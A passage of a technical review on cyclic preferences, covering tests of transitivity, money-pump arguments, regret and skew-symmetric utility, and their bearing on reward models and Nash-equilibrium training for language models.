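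Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing datasets on choices between gambles. In the first, 60 people judged 20 pairs, 12 times in each of four conditions. In the second, 30 people judged ten pairs 20 times each while in a brain scanner. The method could determine every preference in 21% of the possible cycles in the first dataset and 54% in the second. Of these, on average, 19% in the first dataset and 14% in the second were real cycles by the method's standard. Individual people's shares ranged from 2% to 40% in the first dataset and from 0% to 50% in the second.

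These figures count sets of options, and one person can contribute many, so they are not directly comparable with Birnbaum's 1% and 3%. They still suggest that cycles are more common than the earlier tests indicated. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues go further and call their evidence conclusive, because no transitive model in the very broad class they consider could explain a cycle that meets the condition.

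That claim is too strong. The theorem is about a person's true choice probabilities and response times, which the researchers had to estimate from a limited number of answers. In one of their examples of a real cycle, the majorities were 65%, 90% and 60% of 20 answers. The 60% majority is 12 answers, and a fair coin tossed 20 times lands heads at least 12 times about a quarter of the time. The theorem also assumes that the link between strength of preference and speed of response is the same on every occasion. Someone who changes their ranking when tired, and also answers more slowly then, would break that assumption.

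Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) had already criticised the experiment that produced the second dataset, objecting that its index of intransitivity was not based on any quantitative model of choice. In their commentary, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, they reclassified the participants using weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model.

*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that found violations of transitivity using the method Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. People differed greatly, but they were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to evaluate each option as a whole. The debate is therefore moving from whether cycles ever occur to which people and displays produce them.

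### What could produce a stable cycle

A display can have this effect if cycles come from comparing options one feature at a time. Tversky predicted in 1969 that people would be more likely to compare this way when they see the features one at a time, and more likely to score each option separately when they see the options one at a time. His first explanation for cycles was the lexicographic semiorder, the rule the admissions officer uses. One of his students described choosing by payoff when two gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart.

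Later tests count against this rule as a general account. If people follow it, a feature that is the same for both options should not affect their choice. Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered one gamble with prizes of $4.25 and $3.25 and another with prizes of $7.25 and $1.25. When both gambles had a 5% chance of the higher prize, 95% of people preferred the first, but only 7% did when both had a 95% chance. Birnbaum suspects that any real cycles in Tversky's experiment arose because two nearly equal sectors on a disc can look identical, so people may have treated the chances as equal.

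A cycle doesn't require anyone to ignore information. In Tversky's additive difference model, a person compares the options on each feature, transforms each difference and adds up the results:

g(x, y) = φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)).

Suppose the officer leaves differences in social skills unchanged, but squares differences in ability and halves the result. Anna's advantage over Ben is 10 − 4²/2 = 2, and Ben's advantage over Clara is also 2. But Anna's advantage over Clara is 20 − 8²/2 = −12, so the officer prefers Clara to Anna. Tversky proved that with three or more features, this model guarantees transitivity only if every φ is linear, which reduces the model to a single utility. With two features, the two functions must have the same shape, apart from a change of scale. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) develops versions of this model and of the lexicographic rule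 that researchers can compare directly.

Regret can have a similar effect. In the theory that Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, the value of an option depends partly on what the person would miss by not choosing the other one. Take three tickets whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely events happens:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
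| Ticket B | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| Ticket C | $20 | $30 | $10 |

All three tickets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they have equal expected utility. But B pays $20 more than A in one event, while A pays $10 more than B in each of the other two. If missing out on $20 hurts more than twice as much as missing out on $10, the person prefers B to A and, by the same reasoning, C to B and A to C.

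Someone who picks the ticket that is more likely to pay more has the opposite cycle, which works like the three dice described earlier. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around this possibility. They report that cycles can be the most common pattern of preferences over these lotteries, even after considering noisy transitive explanations. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Birnbaum has since argued that changing preferences combined with errors could explain the results.

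The relevant features can also change from pair to pair because of missing information. For example, one laptop listing might give speed and weight, a second weight and battery life, and a third battery life and speed. A buyer compares each pair on the feature both listings give. If the first laptop is lighter than the second, the second has a longer battery life than the third, and the third is faster than the first, the buyer's choices form a cycle. The cycle will recur whenever the buyer sees the same listings, but complete listings might remove it.

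### How many judgements per pair

With one judgement per pair from each person, nobody can tell whether an individual's cycle is real or due to noise. Three judgements per pair are too few to reject weak stochastic transitivity. Someone who firmly prefers A to B and B to C, but finds A and C equally good, will choose C over A three times in a row with probability 1/8. With five judgements per pair, the probability falls to 1/32, so five is the minimum for a significant result at the 5% level, and it is enough only if the person makes the same choice every time.

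People sometimes give different answers when asked about the same pair again, so a useful dataset needs more judgements per pair. The table shows roughly how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real cycle at the 5% significance level. The figures are for three options, independent answers and a cycle that the researcher predicted in advance.

| How often each option beats the next | To reject weak stochastic transitivity | To reject a mixture of rankings |
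|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 7 |
| 80% | 23 | 25 |
| 73% | 40 | 105 |
| 67% | 85 | impossible |
| 60% | 240 | impossible |

The earlier figures of 27 judgements for a 73% cycle and 150 for a 60% cycle were lower because they were based on the average strength of the evidence. With that many judgements, the evidence still has a substantial chance of falling short. The last two entries are impossible because rankings that change can produce the same probabilities. Looking at whole rounds of answers or at response times may still help in those two cases, but only with further assumptions.

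Tversky's main experiment and the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues used 20 judgements per pair, so they could find strong cycles but were likely to miss moderate ones. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect 77% of violations, but they averaged over choice probabilities drawn at random from all those that break the inequality, many of which involve much stronger cycles than people seem to have. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) asked each person every question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. That is enough to test for moderate majority cycles in one person, and spreading the questions over sessions can also show whether the person's preferences change.

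## Whether a cycle should count as an error when learning what people value

Suppose someone judges the same three pairs dozens of times and gives the same cyclic answers each time. A model that predicts the cycle describes that person's choices correctly. But it doesn't follow that the person would defend all three answers, or that someone acting for them should follow all three. Predicting choices doesn't require settling those questions, but choosing for people does, because the system has to pick an option.

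Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, find it more plausible to treat a preference as a lasting disposition, with particular choices as evidence for it, than to equate preferences with choices. If choices were preferences, no set of choices could reveal a cycle, because people choose at different moments and might have had a different consistent ranking at each. If preferences are dispositions, cyclic choices count as evidence of an irrational ranking, but that conclusion should be reconsidered if the person changed their mind partway through. They still regard a lasting cycle as irrational, and their argument is now the standard one.

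### The money pump

A department head offers Mr S three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr S prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the prestige outweighs $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. Like the admissions officer, he uses one criterion when the gap between options is small and another when it is large.

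Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a corrupt dean who charges $20 a swap (the 1955 version has $25):

1. Mr S holds the full professorship and pays $20 to swap it for the assistant one.
2. He pays $20 to swap the assistant professorship for the associate one.
3. He pays $20 to swap the associate professorship for the full one.

Each swap gave him something he preferred, but he now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. The argument assumes that it is always worth paying some amount, however small, for what one strictly prefers, and that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. The conclusion is that his preferences are at fault.

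Gustafsson claims that rational preferences should never force anyone to lose money in any possible situation, however far-fetched, but doesn't claim that cycles are likely to cause such losses. The rarity of corrupt deans is therefore no objection, but the argument also doesn't establish how much harm a cycle does in practice.

### Foresight, refusal and the menu

Suppose Mr S knows all three offers in advance, and only the last swap costs money. He can see that he would accept the last one, so accepting the second means ending up with the full professorship minus $20. He prefers the assistant professorship to that, so he takes the first swap, refuses the second and pays nothing.

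Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, rearrange the offers so that looking ahead causes the loss. Mr S again starts with the full professorship, and accepting any offer ends the bargaining:

1. He can pay $20 to keep the full professorship.
2. If he refuses, he can swap it for the associate professorship for free.
3. If he refuses that too, he can swap it for the assistant professorship for free.

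At the third offer he would take the assistant professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and he would take associate. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship, so he pays the $20. He could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers. If one extra cent never reverses any of his preferences, a longer series of offers can make him pay more than a million dollars.

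An earlier scheme in *Money pump with foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) also worked against people who look ahead, but it needed an exploiter who repeats every refused offer. It also assumed that people would keep trusting their own rationality after making an irrational choice. The newer scheme avoids that assumption because every choice the reasoning recommends ends the bargaining.

Mr S might refuse to trade. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, describes two versions of this reply. Frederic Schick suggested that Mr S would notice what was happening and stop trading. Edward McClennen suggested that he could resolve in advance to avoid the trades that exploit him. A firm resolution would protect him even from the newer scheme. Gustafsson objects that at the third offer Mr S still prefers the assistant professorship, and that having made a plan gives him no reason to follow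 it. If making the plan changes what he prefers, he has escaped by giving up his cyclic preferences, which concedes the argument.

Rabinowicz agrees that rationality does not require people to stick to their plans, but questions whether open exploitation necessarily proves irrationality. A defender of cycles needs to claim only that sticking to a plan is permissible, while Gustafsson needs the stronger claim that it is irrational. That is hard to accept when the plan saves money and has no downside.

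Another version of the argument involves no trades. Mr S chooses once from all three jobs, and whichever he picks, he prefers another. Levy replies that this follows only if his preferences between pairs still apply when he has more than two options. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Staying at home seems cowardly to him if the alternative is the mountains, but not if it is Rome. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome.

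Maurice has no cycle if staying at home out of cowardice counts as a different option from staying at home instead of seeing Rome. But if redescribing the options could remove every cycle, transitivity would rule nothing out, so Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. The bare fact that another option was available fails this test, though cowardice may pass it. Deciding whether someone's preferences are cyclic then requires a judgement about which differences it is rational to care about, and a table of pairwise answers doesn't include that judgement. Researchers can at least check whether pairwise preferences carry over to a choice among all three options by asking people to make that choice too.

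Even if the money pump argument succeeds, it justifies only part of the transitivity that the PGP assumes. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic version covers only cycles of strict preference. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, so is indifferent in both cases, but prefers three lumps to one. Their indifference isn't transitive, but the classic argument doesn't apply because they won't pay to switch between cups they like equally. Gustafsson extended the argument to such cases in 2010, using lotteries and a further principle about choice under risk.

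The money pump argument also doesn't support additivity, the assumption that differences in utility determine every choice probability. The argument is a reason to rule out cycles, but choice probabilities can violate additivity and still have a clear order, with no cycle to exploit.

### Regret and skew-symmetric utility

Regret theory treats some cycles as the result of a consistent rule. In the earlier example of three tickets, the person compares what two tickets would pay in each event s, and prefers x to y when

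Σ P(s) ψ(x(s), y(s)) > 0.

Here P(s) is the probability of the event, and ψ is a skew-symmetric function that measures how glad or sorry the person would be. Regret makes a large gap count for more than the smaller gaps that make it up combined, so the person prefers ticket B to A, C to B and A to C by applying the same rule correctly each time.

Loomes and Sugden's *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* extends the theory to choices among more than two options. It shows that someone who follows the extended theory won't cycle endlessly, and that a money pump can't bankrupt them. The ticket example suggests why. Each ticket pays $30 in one event, $20 in another and $10 in the third, and no two tickets pay the same amount in the same event. When all three are available, they offer the same possible regrets, so there is no reason to pay for a swap.

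Defending a cycle by appealing to regret raises a problem. If people reasonably want to avoid regret, then "ticket A after turning down B" and "ticket A after turning down C" are different outcomes, and the preferences may contain no cycle once the outcomes are fully described. If regret isn't worth avoiding, the cycle is real but harder to defend.

The economist Peter Fishburn developed a more general theory, which Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*, sets out at book length. Its name, skew-symmetric bilinear utility, describes the formula for comparing two lotteries p and q:

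φ(p, q) = Σ pᵢ qⱼ φ(i, j),

where pᵢ is the chance that p gives outcome i, qⱼ is the chance that q gives outcome j, and φ(i, j) is the strength of preference between those outcomes. The person prefers p when the result is positive. In other words, φ is a preference function g that extends to lotteries by averaging. Ordinary expected utility is the special case φ(i, j) = u(i) − u(j).

Suppose all three of Mr S's preferences have strength 1, and consider a lottery that gives each job a probability of 1/3. Compared with the full professorship, the lottery scores 0 if he draws that same job, −1 if he draws the associate professorship and +1 if he draws the assistant professorship. The average is 0, and it is also 0 when the lottery is compared with either of the other jobs. Mr S therefore doesn't prefer any job, or any other lottery over the three jobs, to this lottery. Davidson and colleagues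 define a choice as rational if the person prefers nothing else to it, and the lottery (an example of a maximal lottery) meets that definition despite the cycle. But after the draw, Mr S will prefer another job to the one he has drawn, so he needs the resolve to keep the one he has.

*A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) averages the same kind of function over uncertain events. When each event leads to a definite payoff, the model's formula has the same form as regret theory's. A GPGP also learns a skew-symmetric function of two items, so these theories let us interpret its cycles as part of what a person wants.

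The same behaviour can often support either reading. In a pattern called preference reversal, someone chooses a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but puts a higher price on the second bet, say $5 against $4. Taken at face value, these prices imply that the person prefers the second bet to $4.50 and $4.50 to the first bet. Together with the choice of the first bet over the second, this makes a cycle. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, contrast two explanations. People may process pricing questions differently from choices, in which case the prices are poor evidence of preference, or they may have consistent preferences that are not transitive, as regret theory allows.

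### Spectrum arguments about what is better

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that the relation "better than" may itself not be transitive. Their arguments use a spectrum of cases, each slightly different from the one before. For example, the first case might be a year of agony, rated 100 for intensity. In each later case, the pain is one point milder but lasts twice as long. Many people judge every case worse than the one before it. After 99 steps, the pain is barely noticeable but lasts 2⁹⁹ years, and many people still judge the year of agony to be worse. If all of these judgements are correct, "worse than" forms a cycle.

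Random error is a poor explanation here, because people can hold each judgement after long reflection. Temkin argues that the factors relevant to comparing two outcomes can depend on the pair. Duration may matter most when comparing two similar pains, and intensity when comparing agony with mild discomfort. Chau and colleagues explain some cycles similarly.

Defenders of transitivity can reject the judgement comparing the first and last cases, because nobody can imagine 2⁹⁹ years and intuitions about such a long time may be worthless. They can also reject some of the steps between neighbouring cases. Suppose the badness of a pain is its intensity multiplied by 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, where t is its length in years, so that each extra year adds less than the one before. The first five cases then score 50, 74, 92, 97 and 96. From the fifth case on, each is less bad than the one before it, and the mild pain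 at the end scores only 1. This formula removes the cycle but contradicts most of the steps that people accept.

Broome replies more generally that "better than" is a comparative, like "taller than", and that comparatives are transitive because of what they mean. If so, at least one of the judgements about pain must be false, but we can't tell which from the meaning of "better than". A model that imposes transitivity also has to override one of the judgements, without any argument that it is the false one.

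### How the choice of questions decides the ranking

The questions a survey asks partly determine which preferences the model overrides. Suppose a person picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 80%. A survey asks about only two of the three pairs, and a researcher fits a Bradley–Terry model to a very large number of answers.

| Pair never asked | Fitted ranking | Prediction for that pair | True preference |
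|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A over C, 78% | C over A, 80% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B over A, 90% | A over B, 60% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C over B, 86% | B over C, 70% |

Any of the three options can come first. In each case, the model reproduces both observed probabilities exactly but makes a confident, wrong prediction about the missing pair, so the error can't be detected from the fit.

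Asking about all three pairs equally often shows the conflict but doesn't resolve it. The best-fitting model puts B and C joint first and A last, and its error is 20 percentage points on every pair. Asking about A and B twice as often as the other pairs might seem sensible because that choice is the closest, but it changes the ranking to C, B, A. Collecting more answers in the same proportions won't change these results. Someone who sees only the final ranking can't tell that the survey design produced it.

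A GPGP that treats the items as unrelated predicts 50% for a pair nobody has compared, which accurately reflects the lack of data but isn't useful. This is a drawback when preferences are transitive because, as Benavoli and Azzimonti note, such models need a lot of data to learn transitivity.

### When keeping a cycle preserves a mistake

Suppose someone would rank A first, B second and C third after careful thought. They follow this ranking 90% of the time when comparing A with B or B with C. But the form that compares A with C hides A's main advantage in small print, so they choose C 70% of the time. With enough answers, a GPGP learns that C beats A and reproduces the cycle.

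A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of answers gives A over B and B over C a probability of 57% each, and A over C 63%. It understates the two preferences that the person expressed reliably, but its ranking is the one the person would endorse. Because the model assumes transitivity, the two good comparisons outweigh the bad one. It would give the same result if C over A had been a considered judgement.

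Testing the models on held-out answers can't settle whether a cycle is a mistake. The held-out answers come from the same form and contain the same slips, so the GPGP will predict them better either way. The evidence has to come from outside the comparisons, for example from what people do when they learn that their answers conflict.

### Whether people revise their cycles

People can reject a cycle in their own choices and still approve of the rule that produced it. In interviews after Tversky's 1969 experiments, one student who was faced with their own cycle supposed they must have made a mistake. But when Tversky explained the rule, a lexicographic semiorder, the student thought it was a reasonable way to choose.

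In the experiment reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), people first said which rules they wanted their choices to satisfy, from a list that included transitivity. They then chose between lotteries, and the researchers showed them any conflicts between their choices and those rules and let them reconsider. Many wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit. This supports treating at least some violations as errors by the person's own standards.

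Losing money can have a similar effect. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, traded against people who showed preference reversals, much as the dean trades with Mr S, and the reversals soon became less common. This shows that people will change their answers to stop a loss, but it is weaker evidence that they thought their old answers were wrong.

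All of these experiments used gambles or other stylised choices, so the findings may not extend to moral judgements. Temkin and Rachels know that the judgements in their arguments form a cycle, and they don't take this as proof that one of them is a slip.

### What to do with a cycle

Asking the same question again is the easiest check, and it exposes most random slips when the options clearly differ. It doesn't expose slips caused by small print, because the same form causes the same slip each time. Changing the layout or wording would be more informative. If C stops beating A once A's advantage is easy to see, the form caused the cycle.

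Showing people the cycle reveals whether they object to it, but the procedure can influence the answer. Someone who sees three conflicting choices may feel pressed to change one, and may pick whichever the researcher shows last. A fair test would vary the order, let people keep all three answers, and also ask them to reconsider some consistent sets. If people revise consistent answers just as often, their revisions are little evidence that they object to cycles.

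A system can also report that it is uncertain and leave the decision to the person, as Benavoli and colleagues recommend. But the uncertainty has to come from a model that allows for cycles. If the officer repeats the three cyclic answers a hundred times, the standard deviation of the utility gap between any two applicants falls from 1.41 to 0.07 in a PGP with the settings used earlier, under Laplace's approximation. This leaves almost no uncertainty that the applicants are equally good, although the officer has expressed a preference in every pair. With a model that combines a utility with a general skew-symmetric part, as the GPGP does when its base kernel includes a constant, the system can report the conflict instead.

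The remaining approach is to keep the general model for prediction and impose coherence only when the system has to act. In the example with probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, a researcher could first estimate all three probabilities with a GPGP and then fit a utility to the estimates, giving each pair equal weight. If the survey asked about every pair often enough, B and C tie, even if it asked about some pairs more than others. The researcher still has to choose the weights and the list of options, but these choices are now explicit. The list affects the result, since adding a near copy of A puts C alone in first place, and adding a near copy of C instead puts B alone in first.

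This approach suits cases where nobody yet knows whether a cycle is a mistake, because it keeps the answer that conflicts with the ranking. But a system that goes back to the pairwise preferences at every step can end up making the same trades as Mr S, with the person's money. To act consistently, it should settle on one ranking or rule for a whole series of decisions, and revise it when the person's answers change, not whenever someone offers a swap. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that researchers studying how to learn from preferences over sequences of actions have given too little attention to consistency over time.

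## Scalar rewards and general preference models for language models

Developers of language models also have to turn conflicting judgments into one way of behaving. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives each response a single score. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward function to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses with higher rewards. Like the PGP, RLHF assumes a utility, but it models the utility with a neural network instead of a GP.

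### Fitting a scalar reward

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number, r(y), for a response y to a given prompt. Fitting it means minimising the average over all comparisons of

−ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so r is a utility and can't represent a cycle, however large the network is.

The developers then train the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the policy (the probabilities with which the model produces each response) that is best for this goal:

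π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the original policy. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and fits this formula to the comparisons, but it still uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

An alternative is a network that reads both responses at once and predicts the winner. It can learn a cycle, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out two drawbacks. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 runs of such a network, but only 100 runs of a scalar reward model. The network's predictions also depend on which response comes first, even after training on shuffled pairs, so they aren't skew-symmetric.

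### A vector for each response

The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues gives each response a vector v with an even number of coordinates and compares two responses with a fixed skew-symmetric matrix R:

g(y, y') = (R v(y)) · v(y').

R consists of 2 × 2 blocks, each of which rotates two of the coordinates by 90 degrees. The network runs once per response, and comparing every pair then takes only simple arithmetic. This construction is a finite-rank version of the skew-symmetric operator behind the GPGP, except that a neural network learns the coordinates.

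With two coordinates and vectors of length one, each response is a point on a circle at some angle θ, and the formula becomes

g(y, y') = λ sin(θ' − θ),

where λ is a strength that the network sets for each prompt. The table takes λ = 1 and places three responses at different angles.

| Angles of A, B and C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 30°, 60° | 62% | 62% | 70% |
| 0°, 120°, 240° | 70% | 70% | 30% |

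The responses in the first row have a clear order, while those in the second row form a cycle in which every preference has strength 0.87. With enough coordinates, the model can represent any skew-symmetric table of preferences over a finite set of responses.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They compared response A with response B on one criterion and B with C on another, and chose responses whose results formed a cycle. The general preference model predicted every comparison correctly in their four datasets, while the scalar model got between 50% and 63% right. A scalar model can match at most two of the three pairs in a cycle, or 67%, and three of its four results were close to that limit. The test shows that the new model can learn cycles,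 but not that raters produce them, because the researchers changed the criterion from pair to pair.

They also used both kinds of model to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in three rounds, with two training methods and two sizes of preference model. In all four settings, training with the general preference model led to a higher final win rate against GPT-4-turbo, as judged by an AI. It also led to longer answers, which such judges tend to favour. When the win rates were corrected for length, the scalar reward did better in all four settings.

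### A score plus a cyclic part

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, object that a model with two coordinates can't place a clear winner above a cycle. A response D beats A, B and C only if all three lie within the half-circle running anticlockwise from D, but three points 120 degrees apart can't fit in a half-circle.

Four coordinates solve this problem, with two for the cycle and two to put D ahead. Huang and colleagues claim that, for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycles cannot be represented together with a winner. But their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance and assumes they use every pair of coordinates in the same way. If the vectors can vary, two coordinates could represent the same cycle and two more could represent the winner.

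Their hybrid model adds a separate reward:

g(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + (R v(y)) · v(y').

This has the same structure as a GPGP with a constant in its base kernel, which combines a utility with a general skew-symmetric function. The second part, which Huang and colleagues call cyclic, is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one of their trained models, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so this part also contained some of the ranking.

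The table compares the models on two standard benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ran RewardBench, and Huang and colleagues ran RewardBench 2. Both groups trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons from the same collection. The figures are average scores in percent. For the general and hybrid models, they are the scores with the best number of coordinates tried.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Scalar | General | Hybrid |
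|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 billion | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench | 8 billion | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench 2 | 2 billion | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 8 billion | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The general model's lead is large only in the first row, and it disappears for the 8-billion-parameter models on RewardBench 2. Choosing the best of several versions also favours the general and hybrid models, since there was only one scalar version. The hybrid leads the scalar model at that size by 0.85 points, less than the standard error of about 1.2 points for a single model's average, although the models share some of that error because they answered the same prompts. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's lead on prompts with several equally good answers, but at the larger size this lead was one prompt out of 102.

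These benchmarks can't show whether modelling cycles helps, because a scalar model could answer every question correctly. In RewardBench, a model picks the better of two responses, and in RewardBench 2 it mostly picks the best of four.

Huang and colleagues also used the hybrid model to train a language model in three rounds, shifting weight from the scalar part to the cyclic part. The scalar part's weight fell from 2 to 1.71 and then 1.58, while the cyclic part's rose from 0 to 0.29 and then 0.42. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the trained model had a win rate of 46.8%, against 40.9% with a scalar reward and 42.1% with the general model, both using a standard training method. On another benchmark, this schedule beat fixed equal weights by 1.75 points. The best results therefore came from a method that relied mainly on the scalar part.

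### Several dimensions in reinforcement learning

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* reports the largest gain. For each prompt, the language model writes eight responses. A general preference model with three blocks of two coordinates scores how strongly each response beats the other seven in each block. The method rescales these scores to give every block the same spread, then adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt. Training makes responses with a high total more likely. If the differences between responses start to concentrate in one block, a controller reduces that block's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

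On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general prompts with an AI judge, the method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5%. The same kind of reinforcement learning with an equally large scalar reward model reached 41.9%. The new method's answers were also about 15% shorter, so longer answers don't explain the gain. The method also led on three other benchmarks, but all the main comparisons used the same starting language model.

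The gain probably doesn't come from representing cycles. A single block can already represent a cycle, but the method reached only 44.2% with one block, about two points more than the scalar reward. Most of the improvement came from going from one block to three.

The training step also removes cycles from the signal. If three responses form an even cycle in one block, each beats one and loses to another by the same amount, so all three average scores are zero and the block has no effect. More generally, within a group of responses, each block's average score is a fixed weighted sum of a response's coordinates, like a scalar reward. A natural control would therefore be three separate scalar rewards, rescaled and combined in the same way, but the paper's five baselines don't include this.

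The experiment does support using more than one score. With a single reward, a language model can improve whichever quality the reward model is most sensitive to and neglect the others. Results with the scalar reward peaked before the third pass through the prompts and then declined. Separate scores make this easier to detect. Without the controller, the new method's results also declined, and by the fifth pass they were 8.7 points below those with the controller.

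### Choosing when nothing is best

A system that has learned a real cycle still has to produce a response. One way to choose it is the maximal lottery, a random choice among the options, weighted so that no single option beats it more than half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this the von Neumann winner. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists for any finite set of options. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it.

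In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%. These majorities exceed one half by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In a cycle of three, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. A therefore gets 0.2, B gets 0.3 and C gets 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives

A: 1/3, B: 1/2, C: 1/6.

Against A, this lottery wins with probability 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.5 against B and against C. B gets the largest weight because its only defeat is narrow. C has the largest win but loses clearly to B.

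A utility fitted to these probabilities tied B and C for first place, but adding a near copy of A put C alone in front. The lottery avoids this problem. If someone adds an exact copy of A, the two copies share A's weight of 1/3, and the weights of B and C stay the same.

A lottery is a natural choice for a language model, which already picks its responses at random. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, made this the goal of training. They look for the policy π that maximises its win rate against the strongest possible opponent:

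max over π, min over π' of P(π beats π').

When both sides use the best policy, neither can do better by changing, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, this policy is a maximal lottery over all responses. Adding the penalty keeps the equilibrium closer to the original model and makes it unique.

A policy trained only to beat its latest version could fail to reach the equilibrium, switching from A to C, then to B, and back to A. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains the policy against a mixture of its current and original versions. They prove that after T steps the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Halving τ therefore roughly quadruples the number of steps needed for the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the probability of every response can be adjusted freely,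 which is not true of a real language model.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation, with a large language model as the judge. The best version beat ordinary RLHF in 60% of comparisons. They warn that this does not prove their approach is better, because the two methods used different preference models, which may have differed in quality.

Several later papers build on this work. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies more realistic policies whose parameters affect many responses at once. It finds that simple self-play may be unstable and adds a stabilising step. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object that an average win rate hides rare but serious failures. A response that half the population loves and half hates can have the same average as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable.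 They give bad outcomes more weight and report better safety without a significant loss in overall win rate.

The worst-case goal is open to question. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, note that it is more pessimistic than maximising a reward, since users don't choose the hardest possible rival for each response. The user also sees only one response drawn from the lottery, and if that response is A, most raters would still have preferred C.

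### When the two approaches agree

Koriyama and Liang measure how far preferences are from having a utility by the smallest worst-case error that any utility model can achieve. They call this a measure of non-transitive structure, but it is also above zero for preferences that have a clear order but violate additivity.

They prove that when this error is small, Nash learning's solution is close to the solution for a scalar reward equal to the response's average strength of preference against responses from the original model. In one simple training procedure, the first step gives almost exactly this solution, and the remaining structure affects the result from the second step onwards.

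To see this in the example with probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, suppose the original model produces each response a third of the time, the strength of preference is the log-odds, and the penalty weight is 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After step 1 (scalar reward) | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| After step 2 | 23% | 43% | 34% |
| Equilibrium | 25% | 41% | 34% |

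The scalar solution slightly favours C because C beats A by a large margin. Once A becomes less common, that margin counts for less, and B ranks first. Even with a strong cycle, the final probabilities differ from the scalar solution by at most about five percentage points. A weaker penalty would increase the difference.

A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, which makes it less likely that one of them beats all the others. Suppose a very large number of raters each have a transitive ranking, and every ranking is equally likely. The chance that one response has a majority against every other is:

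| Number of responses | Chance of an overall winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 91% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 9% |

However, with 1,000 raters, the typical majority in this model is only about 51%, so it hardly matters which response the system picks. If the raters also share some view of quality and their remaining differences are symmetric and independent, the majority follows the shared view once there are enough raters, and the cycles disappear. Cycles with large majorities require more systematic disagreement, such as groups of raters with opposing priorities.

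### Whose cycles are they?

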